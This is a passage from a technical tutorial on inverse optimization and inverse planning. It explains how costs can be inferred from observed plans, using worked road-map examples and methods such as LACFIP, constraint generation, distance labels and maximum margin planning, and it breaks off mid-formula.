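Individual costs can also vary within ranges. Suppose C→D and D→F cost 2 and the other five roads cost 1. If the observer changes the cost of one road at a time, any of the five roads that the driver used can cost up to 2, and either of the two that she didn't use can cost 1 or more, without making her trips suboptimal. He can't make all of these changes together, because if A→B and B→D both cost 2, her trip to D costs 4 and the alternative costs 3. If an action occurs in no observed plan and no alternative, the plans don't limit its cost, and Morales and colleagues assign it the minimum of 1.

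Some of the freedom would remain even if the observer saw a trip between every pair of places. Suppose the driver dislikes waiting at the junction at C. The observer could add the wait to the cost of the road into C or to the costs of both roads out of it. A route that passes through C uses one road in and one road out, so its total is the same either way. If a trip starts or ends at C, the choice changes the total of every possible route by the same amount. In general, he can pick any number v for each place and replace the cost of each road from x to y by

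c′(xy) = c(xy) + v(x) − v(y).

Along a route, the numbers for the places in between cancel, so

c′(π) = c(π) + v(start) − v(end).

All routes with the same start and end therefore keep the same order by total cost. *Beyond Uncertainty Sets* (2025) uses this cancellation to make a shortest-path calculation easier. An observer who sees only optimal routes can't distinguish the original costs from the changed ones, but can rule out changes that would make a cost zero or negative. Rewards in inverse reinforcement learning have a similar ambiguity.

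In planning tasks, an action must have the same cost in every state where it occurs, which restricts this freedom but doesn't always remove it. If a robot arm starts and finishes every task holding nothing, it lifts as often as it releases. Adding 1 to the cost of every lifting action and subtracting 1 from the cost of every releasing action then leaves every plan's total cost unchanged.

The costs that fit can also differ greatly. *On the Predictive Power of Shortest-Path Weight Inference* (Coyle, Kraetzl and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three computers joined in a triangle. Messages take the same routes whether the links have weights of 1, 1 and 1 or of 1, 1000 and 1000, even after any one link fails.

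### The feasible cost set is a cone

The *feasible cost set* consists of all cost functions under which every observed plan is optimal. Xu and Zhang (1995), in *An inverse problem of the weighted shortest path problem*, found that for one observed path this set is a *polyhedral cone*. With several observed plans, the feasible set is the intersection of the individual plans' cones, which is also a polyhedral cone.

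"Cone" here means that if a cost function fits, so does any positive multiple of it, and if two cost functions fit, so does their sum. Both properties hold because the inequalities stay true when multiplied by a positive number or added together. So if two observers propose different cost functions that both fit, the average of the two functions also fits. "Polyhedral" means that the cone has finitely many flat sides, one for each inequality that the others don't already imply.

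The cone for the seven-road map has seven dimensions, one per road. It is easier to picture if the five roads that the driver used all cost p and the two that she didn't use both cost q. Her trip to D is then optimal if 2p ≤ p + q, and her trip to F is optimal if 3p ≤ 2p + q. Both conditions reduce to p ≤ q. On a graph with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, the feasible costs fill the wedge between the diagonal and the vertical axis. Along each ray from the origin, the ratio of q to p is fixed and only the unit changes. Tying the costs of similar roads together reduces seven unknown costs to two, and is a drastic form of the correlation constraints that Burton and Toint studied in 1994.

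The observed trips tie in cost with their alternatives on the diagonal, where p = q, and cost less when p < q. More generally, Ahmadian, Bhaskar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Algorithms for Inverse Optimization Problems* that costs in the interior of the cone make the given solutions the only optimal ones. A *weak fit* allows ties, so any costs in the cone fit weakly. A *strict fit* requires each observed plan to cost less than every unobserved alternative.

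Xu and Zhang also relate the edges of the cone to minimal cutsets. A cutset is a group of roads such that every route from the start to the destination uses at least one of them. On the way from A to D, the roads A→B and A→C form one cutset, and B→D and C→D form another. If the two roads in one cutset cost 1 and all other roads are free, both routes to D cost 1. Adding the cost patterns for the two cutsets gives each of the four roads a cost of 1, which explains why the trip to D is optimal when the roads have equal costs.

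At the tip of the cone, every action costs zero, which is uninformative. Requiring every cost to be at least 1 excludes this solution and stops the observer from shrinking the costs indefinitely.

### The smallest total cost

Morales and colleagues define an *ideal cost function* as one that makes every observed plan optimal. The best ideal cost function is the one with the smallest total over all actions:

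minimise Σ c(a), subject to c(π) ≤ c(π′) for every observed plan π and each of its alternatives π′,

where every c(a) is a whole number of at least 1. On the seven-road map, the total can't be below 7, and setting every cost to 1 reaches it. Every route then ties with its alternatives, so the fit is weak.

The argument for this rule is that it raises a cost above the minimum only if the observed plans require it. But a small total isn't evidence about the driver, and it depends on how the modeller divides the actions. If a mapmaker splits C→D into two stretches, each stretch must cost at least 1, so the whole road must cost at least 2. A→B→D then costs strictly less than A→C→D, even though the driver hasn't changed.

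An ideal cost function may not exist. Morales and colleagues therefore also define a *maximal cost function*, which makes as many observed plans optimal as possible. They use the total cost only to break ties:

first maximise the number of observed plans that are optimal under c, then minimise Σ c(a).

When all the plans can be optimal together, this rule gives the same answer as the ideal rule, so every road on the seven-road map again costs 1. On the three-place map, the driver's two detours contradict each other, so only one can be optimal. The observer can make the detour to B optimal by raising A→B to 2, or the detour to C optimal by raising A→C to 2, leaving the other three roads at 1. Both solutions make one detour optimal and have a total cost of 5, so they tie under the rule.

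The observer can choose the cost function under which the most plans are optimal. This makes sense if most of the plans are in fact optimal and a few are mistakes or belong to someone else. It also gives the observer a cost function for any set of plans, even if none of them can be optimal. But it ignores how far a plan is from optimal, so a one-minute detour counts as much against a cost function as a one-hour detour.

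### Making the observed plans strictly cheapest

A planner that uses costs of 1 for every road may well send the driver to D through C, because the routes tie. Morales and colleagues' *strict cost function* prevents this. It replaces the condition for an optimal plan with

c(π) + 1 ≤ c(π′),

and otherwise follows the maximal rule. On the seven-road map, the two inequalities that matter become

c(AB) + c(BD) + 1 ≤ c(AC) + c(CD),

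c(AC) + c(CE) + c(EF) + 1 ≤ c(AB) + c(BD) + c(DF).

Adding them and cancelling the roads that appear on both sides gives

c(CE) + c(EF) + 2 ≤ c(CD) + c(DF).

The left-hand side is at least 4, so C→D and D→F must together cost at least 4. The other five roads cost at least 5 in total, so the smallest possible sum is 9. Setting C→D and D→F to 2 and every other road to 1 gives this total. The trip to D then costs 2, while its alternative costs 3. The trip to F costs 3, compared with 4 through B and D and 5 through C and D. No other whole-number costs total 9 and give a strict fit.

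Without the margin of 1, there may be no smallest total. If fractions were allowed and any margin were enough, the observer could set C→D and D→F to 1.1, then 1.01, then 1.001, and always find a smaller total that still gave a strict fit. Ahmadian and colleagues require whole numbers for the same reason.

They also minimise the largest cost instead of the total. Like Faragó and colleagues, they are concerned with telecommunications networks, where some routing protocols accept no link length above 63. *Inapproximability Results for the Inverse Shortest Paths Problem with Integer Length* considers both this aim and that of keeping the longest prescribed path short. On the seven-road map, a strict fit needs a largest cost of at least 2, and three of the 47 cost functions with costs of 1 or 2 fit strictly. All three have a largest cost of 2, but minimising the total can decide among them.

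A network administrator has good reason to demand a strict fit, because he wants traffic on exactly the routes he prescribed. An observer has less reason, because if the driver is indifferent between two routes to D, she still has to take one, and a strict fit treats that choice as a preference. More observations may help, but the rule then has to specify whether observed routes may tie. Suppose she goes from A to F by A→C→E→F on one day and by A→C→D→F on another. Under Ahmadian and colleagues' definition, the two observed routes may tie, as long as both cost less than the route through B. The integer program that Morales and colleagues print compares each plan with every alternative, observed or not, so it can count at most one of the two as optimal.

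Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, avoid the edges of the cone in another way, by choosing the *incenter*, the direction that makes the largest angle with the cone's boundary. In the simplified picture with costs p and q, the incenter is halfway between the diagonal and the vertical axis, so q is about 2.41 times p. On the full seven-road map, if the boundary includes the points where a road's cost falls to zero, the incenter gives the five used roads a cost of 1, C→D a cost of 3 and D→F a cost of 1 + √6, or about 3.45.

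The argument for the incenter is that it is robust to noisy data, since a slight shift in the cone's boundary is least likely to exclude it. The *circumcenter* instead minimises the largest angle to any cost function in the cone, which limits how far the choice can be from the agent's true costs. Unlike the incenter, it is generally intractable to compute.

### Staying close to a prior estimate

An observer often has a rough idea of the costs before he sees any plans, for example from road lengths. Let c̄(a) be this prior estimate for action a. Morales and colleagues refine it by looking for costs that make as many plans as possible optimal and, among those, minimising the total absolute change,

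Σ |c(a) − c̄(a)|.

Burton and Toint require every observed path to be optimal and minimise half the sum of the squared changes,

½ Σ (c(a) − c̄(a))².

They chose squares mainly because the method is widely used and leads to manageable calculations.

Suppose the prior estimate is 2 for A→C and 1 for every other road. The trip to D is already optimal, because it costs 2 and the alternative costs 3. The trip to F costs 4, but the route through B and D costs 3, so the prior has to change. In *Inverse optimization problems with multiple weight functions*, Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga (2022) reprove Hajdu's theorem that, for one observed path, the smallest total absolute change equals the path's excess over the cheapest one, which here is 1. If the prior costs are whole numbers, whole-number changes are enough.

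With whole-number costs of at least 1, there are four ways to remove the excess with a total change of 1, and all four keep the trip to D optimal. The table shows the checks for these four and two other answers.

| Change to the prior | A→B→D (observed) | A→C→D | A→C→E→F (observed) | A→B→D→F | A→C→D→F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A→C to 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Raise A→B to 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
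| Raise B→D to 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Raise D→F to 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Least squares | 2⅓ | 2⅚ | 3½ | 3½ | 4 |
| Strict fit: raise D→F to 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The first four answers are equally close to the prior but describe different drivers. One driver minds A→C less than the observer thought, and another minds D→F more. The answers also differ in which routes tie, so a planner could behave differently depending on which answer it uses.

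Least squares gives a single answer. The routes A→C→E→F and A→B→D→F have six roads between them, and lowering the cost of a road on the first route or raising one on the second reduces the excess by the same amount. The sum of squared changes is smallest when all six costs change by 1/6. A→C falls to 11/6, C→E and E→F fall to 5/6, and A→B, B→D and D→F rise to 7/6, while C→D stays at 1. The sum of squared changes is then 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6, compared with 1 if a single road changes by 1.

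This answer depends on Burton and Toint's weaker requirement that costs be at least zero. If every cost must be at least 1, the costs of C→E and E→F can't fall, and the costs of the other four roads change by a quarter each.

Burton and Toint describe the calculation as a projection. The feasible cost set is convex, meaning it contains every point on the line between any two of its members, and it has exactly one point nearest to the prior. If the prior does not fit, that point is on the boundary, so some observed plan will tie with an alternative. In the example, the route through E and the route through B and D both cost 3½. A strict fit requires a margin. With the whole-number margin of 1, the single nearest answer by absolute change is to raise D→F to 3.

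The choice between absolute and squared change should depend on how the prior might be wrong. Absolute change makes more sense if the prior is accurate apart from one road, perhaps because of new roadworks, since a large change to a single cost is then believable. Squared change makes more sense if the prior is slightly wrong everywhere, since it favors small changes to many costs. Either way, the prior sets the unit, so the observer doesn't need a separate convention to fix the scale.

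Errors in a prior can also carry over into the inferred costs. If the observer had started with a cost of 50 for D→F, both trips would have been optimal and he would have kept the 50. Coyle and colleagues examined this problem in the Rocketfuel project, which inferred the weights of internet links by choosing those with the smallest absolute difference from the links' transmission delays. But Cisco equipment by default sets a link's weight according to its capacity, not its delay, and at least one network operator was known to deviate systematically from Rocketfuel's assumption.

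### Plans that no costs can separate

Some ties remain whatever rule the observer chooses. Suppose a household cancels its gym, magazine and streaming subscriptions, in that order. It could have cancelled them in any of six orders and reached the same goal. If two plans π and π′ contain the same actions equally often, then n(π, a) = n(π′, a) for every action a, and

c(π) = Σ n(π, a) c(a) = Σ n(π′, a) c(a) = c(π′).

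A cost function that gives each action one fixed cost assigns the same total cost to all six orders, so it cannot give the observed order a strictly lower cost than the other five. A strict fit is therefore impossible whenever an observed plan has an unobserved reordering that also reaches the goal.

The argument holds only if the actions themselves are the same. A driver who visits B and then C uses different roads from one who visits C and then B, so the two trips can have different costs. In Hasada and Honma's model, a destination adds the same value wherever it comes in a tour, but the travel cost depends on the order.

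An observer can avoid the problem by treating reorderings as one plan. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) describes unordered top-quality planning, which looks for all plans up to a given cost but needs only one from each group with the same actions. The observer could likewise require a plan to cost less than every alternative with different actions, but let its reorderings tie. He would then learn what the household prefers to cancel, but not in what order.

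### Costs that depend on the state

If the order matters to the agent, the cost of an action has to depend on the state in which the agent performs it. The cost of a plan becomes

c(π) = Σ c(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n,

where sᵢ₋₁ is the state just before action aᵢ. Cancelling the magazine may be harder for a household that has already given up the gym, and then the six orders no longer need to have the same cost.

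*Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022) gives an example of an action that costs 1 if a certain fact is false and 6 if it is true. A modeller can split this action in two, as with the ring road at rush hour and at night. But if the cost depends on ten such facts, there may be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, each with its own unknown cost. A formula can reduce the number of unknown costs. In Speck's drone example, the cost of flying between two grid cells is the distance between them, measured along the rows and columns, so one formula replaces a separate cost for every pair of cells.

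The observer also needs more varied plans. In classical planning, he can work out the state before each action from the start state and the known effects, but he has to see the agent choose in different states. Suppose the household always cancels the gym before the magazine. If this order is strictly cheaper, then

c(gym, magazine kept) + c(magazine, gym gone) < c(magazine, gym kept) + c(gym, magazine gone).

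This is one inequality in four unknown costs, and seeing the household repeat this choice would not add another. It would help to observe tasks that start after one subscription has ended, or tasks in which the household has to cancel only one and can choose which.

If state-dependent costs let every action have a separate cost in every state, the observer can give any single plan that never repeats a state a lower total cost than every alternative, just as he can for a single route on a road map. He can even explain the robot arm's needless move of block D by supposing that lifting B is very costly while D is still on C. To keep the explanation falsifiable, he should decide in advance which facts may affect which costs, and use the same costs for all the plans.

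## Computing the costs

An observer can write down every inequality by hand for the seven-road map, but larger maps have too many, because each alternative plan adds one. A ten-by-ten grid where an agent can step in four directions has only 360 moves, but about 4 × 10¹⁹ routes between opposite corners that never visit a cell twice. The observer therefore needs a way to find costs that satisfy all the inequalities without listing them.

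### Comparing each plan with k alternatives

LACFIP, the algorithm of Morales and colleagues, compares each observed plan with a limited number of alternatives, k. It works as follows:

1. For each observed plan, run a top-k planner, which returns the k cheapest plans for a task instead of just one.
2. Build a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.
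3. Solve it for the largest number of observed plans that can be optimal together. Call this number Q.
4. Add the condition that exactly Q plans are optimal, and solve again for the smallest total cost.

The program has three kinds of unknown. The cost of action a is y(a). For an observed plan π and a listed alternative π′, z(π, π′) is 1 if π has to cost no more than π′, and 0 otherwise. Finally, x(π) is 1 if π counts as optimal. If K(π) is the number of alternatives listed for π, the main constraints are

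Σ y(a) over the actions in π ≤ Σ y(a) over the actions in π′ + M(1 − z(π, π′)),

K(π) − Σ z(π, π′) ≤ M(1 − x(π)).

The large constant M lets z turn the first constraint on or off. When z is 1, the term with M vanishes, and π must cost no more than π′. When z is 0, the right-hand side is so large that the inequality holds whatever the costs are. The left-hand side of the second constraint counts the alternatives allowed to cost less than π, so x can be 1 only if there are none. M has to be larger than any cost difference the solution might need, or the first constraint will rule out costs that fit.

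On the three-place map, the driver's two detours contradict each other, so the first solution gives Q = 1. The second gives a total cost of 5. Solving twice avoids weighing the two aims against each other. With a single objective and badly chosen weights, the solution could make one fewer plan optimal just to lower the total cost by a few units.

Morales and colleagues prove that LACFIP finds a best maximal cost function if the list contains every alternative. With a shorter list it may still find one, but Q can also be too high, because the program compares each plan only with the listed alternatives. Suppose the observer wants to stay close to the prior in which A→C costs 2 and every other road costs 1. If the only alternative listed for the trip to F is A→C→D→F, which costs 4 like the observed route, LACFIP keeps the prior and counts both trips as optimal, although A→B→D→F costs only 3.

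Even a long list can miss important alternatives. Between opposite corners of the ten-by-ten grid, 48,620 routes have the minimum of 18 moves. If all moves cost the same, a list of 10,000 alternatives doesn't cover even these routes. In other domains, reorderings of the same actions can fill the list. Ten actions that work in any order can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and comparing an observed plan with any of its reorderings gives only the constraint 0 ≤ 0. A planner that returns one plan per set of actions would avoid this waste.

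Morales and colleagues tested LACFIP on a ten-by-ten grid and three standard planning domains, with 10, 100 or 1,000 observed plans and k between 10 and 10,000. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. Running time depended most on k. When k was low, the planner found the alternatives in a few seconds, and the mixed-integer program took most of the time. From k = 1,000 upwards, the planner took most of the time, and in some runs it used the full 30 minutes, so the mixed-integer program never started. For some tasks in the cocktail-mixing and package-delivery domains, LACFIP produced no costs within the time limit when k exceeded 100.

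The program also becomes harder to solve as the number of observed plans grows. On the grid, two runs timed out with 10 plans and 12 timed out with 100. The program has one z variable for each pair of plan and alternative, so 1,000 plans with 10,000 alternatives each would require ten million z variables.

### Letting the planner find the alternatives

Most alternatives are so costly that they never come close to undercutting an observed plan. An observer can leave them out by adding an inequality only when the current costs violate it. This is called constraint generation:

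1. Start with any costs, such as a prior estimate.
2. Find an optimal plan for each observed task under the current costs.
3. If this plan costs less than the observed one, add the inequality that compares them.
4. Find the best costs that satisfy all the inequalities added so far, and return to step 2. Stop when no observed plan is undercut.

With the prior above, the planner returns A→B→D for the trip to D, which is the observed route. For the trip to F it returns A→B→D→F at a cost of 3, while the observed route costs 4. The observer adds

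c(AC) + c(CE) + c(EF) ≤ c(AB) + c(BD) + c(DF)

and looks for the nearest costs that satisfy it. One answer is to lower A→C to 1. Every road then costs 1, the planner finds nothing cheaper than the observed routes, and the procedure stops after adding one of the three possible inequalities.

A strict fit can take longer. The planner now has to return the cheapest plan other than the observed one, and the observer adds an inequality unless that plan costs at least 1 more than the observed plan. In the table, the solver's first answer satisfies the only inequality added so far but violates two others.

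| Current costs | A→B→D and its cheapest alternative | A→C→E→F and its cheapest alternative | Alternatives added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2 and 3 | 4 and 3 | A→B→D→F |
| Prior with A→C lowered to 1 and A→B raised to 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 3 | A→C→D, A→C→D→F |
| Prior with D→F raised to 3 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 | None |

The procedure must stop because there are only finitely many simple plans, and any plan that violates the condition must be new, since the current costs satisfy every inequality already on the list. The final costs are also the best under the observer's rule, because they are the best for a shorter list of inequalities and adding the rest could not produce better ones. If at some point no costs satisfy the list, then no costs fit the plans.

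These guarantees require a planner that finds optimal plans. A faster planner that may return suboptimal plans is still useful in early rounds, since any lower-cost plan it finds gives a valid inequality. But when it finds none, the observer has to run an optimal planner before stopping.

If the plans contradict each other, the observer can keep LACFIP's variable x for each plan and add alternatives only for the plans that the program currently marks as optimal. The planner needs to run only once per task, even if the observer has many plans for that task. In the tests by Morales and colleagues, even the sets of 1,000 plans came from at most 50 tasks.

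Burton and Toint used a method of this kind in 1992. It starts from the prior, computes shortest paths and picks the observed route that exceeds its shortest alternative by the most. It then changes the costs so that the two routes cost the same, ignoring any stretches they share. If a later change makes an earlier inequality unnecessary, the method drops that inequality. In the example, the first step changes the cost of each of the six roads on A→C→E→F and A→B→D→F by 1/6, which already gives the least-squares answer.

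The list stayed short in Burton and Toint's tests. For a city network of 822 places and 1,447 roads with 6,806 observed routes, the method took 468 iterations, and only 229 inequalities held with equality at the end. For a grid of 3,600 places with 650 observed routes, it took 171 iterations, and 162 inequalities held with equality. Computing the shortest paths took a substantial part of the effort. Burton and Toint chose the method partly because a new observed route requires only a modest update, so an observer who receives trips every day does not have to start again.

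Constraint generation also works when the forward problem is an integer program, in which some decisions must be whole numbers. Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, describe it as a cutting-plane algorithm. Each new inequality rules out the current guess but no cost function that fits. In one of their examples, two coefficients start at estimates of 2 and −1. The first cut changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, and the second to 0.4 and 0.6, which is the answer. Bulut and Ralphs credit Wang with a similar algorithm in 2009, and say that practical software would need a more sophisticated version than theirs.

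Bulut and Ralphs also show that when the forward problem is hard, it is coNP-complete to decide whether any costs within a given distance of the prior make the observed solution optimal. A short list of conflicting alternatives can prove that none do, but proving that some do requires showing that no alternative undercuts the observed solution, which may mean solving a hard forward problem. The corresponding forward question, whether a solution at least as good as a given value exists, is NP-complete, and such a solution is itself a short proof that the answer is yes.

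### Replacing routes with distance labels

On a road map, a different set of inequalities can replace the whole list of routes. Choose a start s and give each place v a number w(v), called its distance label, with w(s) = 0. For every road from x to y, require

w(y) ≤ w(x) + c(xy).

Adding these inequalities along any route from s to t shows that w(t) is no more than the cost of that route. This holds for every route to t, including those that nobody has listed. If the observed route π also satisfies

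c(π) ≤ w(t),

then no alternative can cost less. The labels also don't exclude any costs that fit, because if π is optimal, the lowest costs of reaching each place from s satisfy all the conditions.

Under the prior, the highest possible labels for trips from A are 1 for B, 2 for C, 2 for D, 3 for E and 3 for F. The observed trip to F costs 4, which is more than F's label, so the prior doesn't fit. Raising the cost of D→F to 2 raises F's label to 4, which matches the observed trip.

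The labels come from linear programming duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. For the least-cost route to t, the dual is to make t's label as high as the road inequalities allow. Ahuja and Orlin apply the same idea to any linear program. A given solution is optimal exactly when some solution of the dual has the same value, so the observer can search for costs and dual values together.

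Stephen Vavasis suggested the labels to Burton and Toint while their paper was under review. With m roads and n places, there are at most mn road inequalities, plus one condition for each observed route and one for each start. A standard method can therefore solve the problem in polynomial time. Burton and Toint considered this important in theory but worried that n² extra unknowns would slow the calculation in practice. The observer can reduce the number by using labels only for starts that occur in the data. On the ten-by-ten grid, each start requires 360 road inequalities, so 50 starts require 18,000. To allow for conflicting plans, he can relax the last condition to

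c(π) ≤ w(t) + M(1 − x(π)).

This would give grid tasks the guarantee that LACFIP has only when it lists every alternative.

For a single trip and a prior, Ahuja and Orlin show that one shortest-path calculation is enough to minimise the total absolute change. For each road from x to y on the observed route but not on the cheapest one, the observer lowers the cost by

c(xy) + w(x) − w(y).

In the trip to F, this is 0 for A→C and C→E and 1 for E→F, so E→F falls to 0. But the answer depends on which labels he uses. He could instead label each place with the lowest cost from A to F, which is 3, minus the lowest cost from that place to F. C's label is then 1 and E's is 2, so A→C falls to 1 and E→F doesn't change. Both answers change the costs by a total of 1. The formula also ignores minimum costs. Lowering E→F to 0 breaks the rule that every action costs at least 1, and on some maps the formula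 can give a road a negative cost.

If the observer gives some changes more weight than others, the single-trip problem becomes a minimum-cost flow problem, which standard software can solve. To minimise the largest change to any road's cost instead, he finds the loop with the lowest average cost per road, travelling the observed route backwards with its costs negated. In the example, this loop goes from A to F through B and D and returns along the observed route. Its average cost is (3 − 4)/6 = −1/6, so the largest change is 1/6.

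Distance labels suit road maps because a computer can store a label for every place. In a planning task, every state would need its own label, and every action would need an inequality for each state in which the agent can perform it. If several states satisfy the goal, the observed plan must cost no more than the label of any of them. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow up to 1,048,576 states, and there are 58,941,091 ways to arrange ten blocks in stacks on a table. A planner can often solve such a task after visiting only a small fraction of the states, so constraint generation is usually more practical.

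### Using other trips to drop alternatives

Other observed trips can show that an alternative is redundant. Suppose an alternative from s to t passes through a place i, and trips from s to i and from i to t were also observed. If either part of the alternative isn't an observed route, the alternative is redundant, because joining the observed routes for the two parts gives another alternative that costs no more. Mahajan, Spring and colleagues (2002) used this in *Inferring Link Weights using End-to-End Measurements* to infer the weights that internet providers assign to the links between their routers.

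For the same reason, the driver's trip to D made A→C→D→F redundant on the seven-road map.

If the observer has a route for every pair of places, each pair keeps at most one alternative per intermediate place. With n places, there are about n² pairs and at most n intermediate places, so at most about n³ inequalities remain. The actual number is much lower because most of the remaining alternatives pass through several intermediate places. Mahajan and colleagues also avoid listing redundant alternatives by extending routes step by step and keeping only those that pass the test.

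The rule is much weaker when trips are missing. If the observer doesn't know how the driver gets from s to i, he can't use i to rule out an alternative, and the n³ limit no longer applies. Mahajan and colleagues had routes for between 54% and 88% of router pairs in the six networks they studied. These figures include routes they inferred by treating every part of an observed shortest path as a shortest path and by assuming that routes are the same in both directions. For Sprint's network of 323 routers, they started with 54% of pairs, and when they tried to repeat the calculation with less of the data, too many inequalities remained for them to solve it.

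They later decided it was safer to use the inferred routes only to remove inequalities, not to add new ones, because measurements can include detours. Treating part of a detour as another shortest path adds more false comparisons.

Another rule needs no extra trips. In *Inapproximability Results for the Inverse Shortest Paths Problem with Integer Length*, Andreas Bley (2005) shows that an observer needs to compare a route only with alternatives that leave it once and don't meet it again until they rejoin it for good. These comparisons also cover alternatives that make two separate detours. There can still be exponentially many single detours, but an algorithm that finds the two shortest paths can identify a violated inequality, as constraint generation requires.

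### When small whole numbers make the problem hard

If costs can be fractions, finding costs on a road map is easy in theory. Ahuja and Orlin prove that whenever a forward problem with linear costs has a polynomial-time algorithm, so does its inverse, whether the aim is to minimise the total change in costs or the largest single change. Their proof uses the ellipsoid method, which can handle an enormous list of inequalities if another algorithm can quickly find a violated one. Specialised algorithms for particular problems are usually faster, but the proof doesn't provide them.

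The problem becomes hard if the costs must be small whole numbers and each prescribed route must be the only shortest one. Bley proves that even approximating the best answer is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem in NP. His proof turns a known NP-complete problem, choosing some of the given sets so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen set, into a road map. If such a choice exists, some costs fit the prescribed routes and give the longest one a length of 7. If it doesn't, some prescribed route has length at least 8 under any costs that fit. An algorithm that always came within a factor of less than 8/7 of the best answer could therefore determine whether such a choice exists.

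Bley extends the result to the largest cost of a single road by adding a direct road for each prescribed route. Each direct road must cost at least 1 more than its route, so the numbers become 8 and 9. Ahmadian and colleagues later raised the second limit in the table.

| Aim | NP-hard to approximate within any factor below | Known algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the longest prescribed route short | 8/7 (Bley) | Within a factor of half the number of places (Bley) |
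| Keep the largest road cost small | 3/2 (Ahmadian and colleagues) | The same factor in general (Bley); at most 1 above the best when the groups of routes share no places, and exact for one start and destination (Ahmadian and colleagues) |
| Keep the total of all road costs small | 91/90 (Bley) | Within a factor proportional to the number of places (Bley) |

The last row applies to the strict cost function of Morales and colleagues because, when every observed plan can be the only optimal one, their rule also minimises a total of whole-number costs. So no fast method can find the exact minimum for every road map unless P equals NP, even though road maps are simple planning tasks.

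Bley's algorithm first finds fractional costs, then scales them up and rounds them, which can make them larger than necessary. Suppose the first step on the seven-road map returns the strict fit in which C→D and D→F cost 2 and the other roads cost 1. These costs are already whole numbers, but the algorithm still triples them, so the largest is 6 when it could be 2. A factor of three is the most that the guarantee allows with six places.

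Ahmadian and colleagues do better in their special cases by rounding the distance labels before the costs. The cost of an observed route is the difference between the labels at its two ends, so observed routes between the same places that must tie still tie after rounding, whereas rounding each road's cost separately could break the tie.

Hardness results describe the worst cases. Bley reports that standard integer-programming software usually solves the problems that arise in planning real telecommunications networks. An observer who wants to learn a driver's preferences can also avoid much of the difficulty by accepting fractions or large whole numbers, because a preference of 13 to 10 is as believable as one of 2 to 1. Small numbers do matter for network equipment.

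### Which procedure to use

Distance labels are the natural choice for a road map, or any other task with few enough states to store, because they cover every alternative in a single program. If the map is large and the trips have many different starts, the labels may need too much memory, and Burton and Toint's method is a better choice. An observer with a single trip and a good prior needs only one shortest-path calculation, provided the resulting costs are not below any required minimum.

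For larger planning tasks, constraint generation is the better choice if an optimal planner can solve each task repeatedly. The observer can start with ten or a hundred alternatives from a top-k planner, as LACFIP does, and then use the optimal planner to find the missing ones. If he runs out of time, he can still use the latest costs, and run the planner once more on each task to see which observed plans are optimal under them.

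LACFIP on its own makes sense when the tasks are small enough to list every alternative, or when approximate costs will do. Raising k to 10,000 can use up the available time without including the alternative that matters, so it is usually better to spend the same half hour on a moderate k followed by a check with an optimal planner.

Mahajan and colleagues' pruning rule works best when the observer knows the routes between most pairs of places, as a network operator might. One driver's trips rarely cover that many pairs, but her regular journeys may still rule out some alternatives before the calculation begins.

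## Allowing for plans that are not optimal

On the three-place map, no positive costs make both of the driver's detours optimal. If she knew about the direct roads and her costs didn't change between the trips, at least one detour was a mistake, and the observer has to decide how much a mistake should count.

Morales and colleagues define a maximal cost function by how many plans it makes optimal, without measuring how far the others are from optimal. This works well when a few plans contain arbitrary mistakes, but badly when most plans are slightly off. If a driver wastes a minute on every trip, her true costs score zero, and any false costs that make one trip optimal score higher.

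Two other approaches account for how far a plan is from optimal. One assigns each plan a penalty equal to its suboptimality gap, which is its cost minus the cost of the lowest-cost plan for the same task. The other assumes that the agent chooses partly at random and is less likely to choose plans with higher costs.

### Charging each plan its suboptimality gap

To minimise the total gap, the observer gives each observed plan π an error variable ε(π), also called its slack, and relaxes the inequalities:

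minimise Σ ε(π), subject to c(π) ≤ c(π′) + ε(π) for every observed plan π and each of its alternatives π′,

with every ε(π) at least 0 and every c(a) at least 1. The solver makes each ε(π) as small as the inequalities permit, and the smallest permitted value is the plan's suboptimality gap. If the observer accepts fractional costs, this is a linear program without the yes-or-no variables that LACFIP needs. A planner can still supply the inequalities as they become necessary.

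On the three-place map, the detour to B costs c(AC) + c(CB) − c(AB) more than the direct road, and the detour to C costs c(AB) + c(BC) − c(AC) more. These gaps add up to c(CB) + c(BC), so their total can't be less than 2. If every road costs 1, each gap is 1. If A→B costs 2 instead, the gaps are 0 and 2. The total is the same, but counting optimal plans would select the second solution because it makes one detour optimal. Minimising the sum of the squared gaps would select the first, where the sum is 2 instead of 4.

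Repeated trips can break the tie. If the driver makes the detour to B nine times and the detour to C once, the total gap is 10 when every road costs 1, but only 2 when A→B costs 2. The sum is also sensitive to rare, large mistakes, since one trip on which she was lost for an hour adds as much as sixty trips that each took a minute too long.

Without the floor of 1, the observer could set every cost to zero and every gap would disappear. Forbidding zeros wouldn't help, because halving all the costs halves all the gaps, so repeated halving could make them as small as he liked. He could instead require the costs to add up to 1, but individual actions could still cost zero, which is enough to make both detours look optimal.

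The gap, as a function of the costs, is called the *suboptimality loss*. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues use two of its properties in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025). It is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, and it is easy to reduce. The observer finds the lowest-cost plan under the current costs, then lowers the cost of each action that the observed plan uses more often than the lowest-cost plan does, and raises the cost of each action that it uses less often.

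### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, combined slack with a demand that the observed plan be clearly better than the others. They wanted a robot to learn from examples how to cross open country. Their costs depend on features of each place, such as its colour in a satellite image, so that the robot can use them on new maps. If w is the list of weights on the features and c_w the resulting cost function, their method solves

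minimise ½‖w‖² + (κ/m) Σ bᵢ ζᵢ^q,

subject to c_w(πᵢ) ≤ c_w(π′) − L(π′, πᵢ) + ζᵢ for every plan π′.

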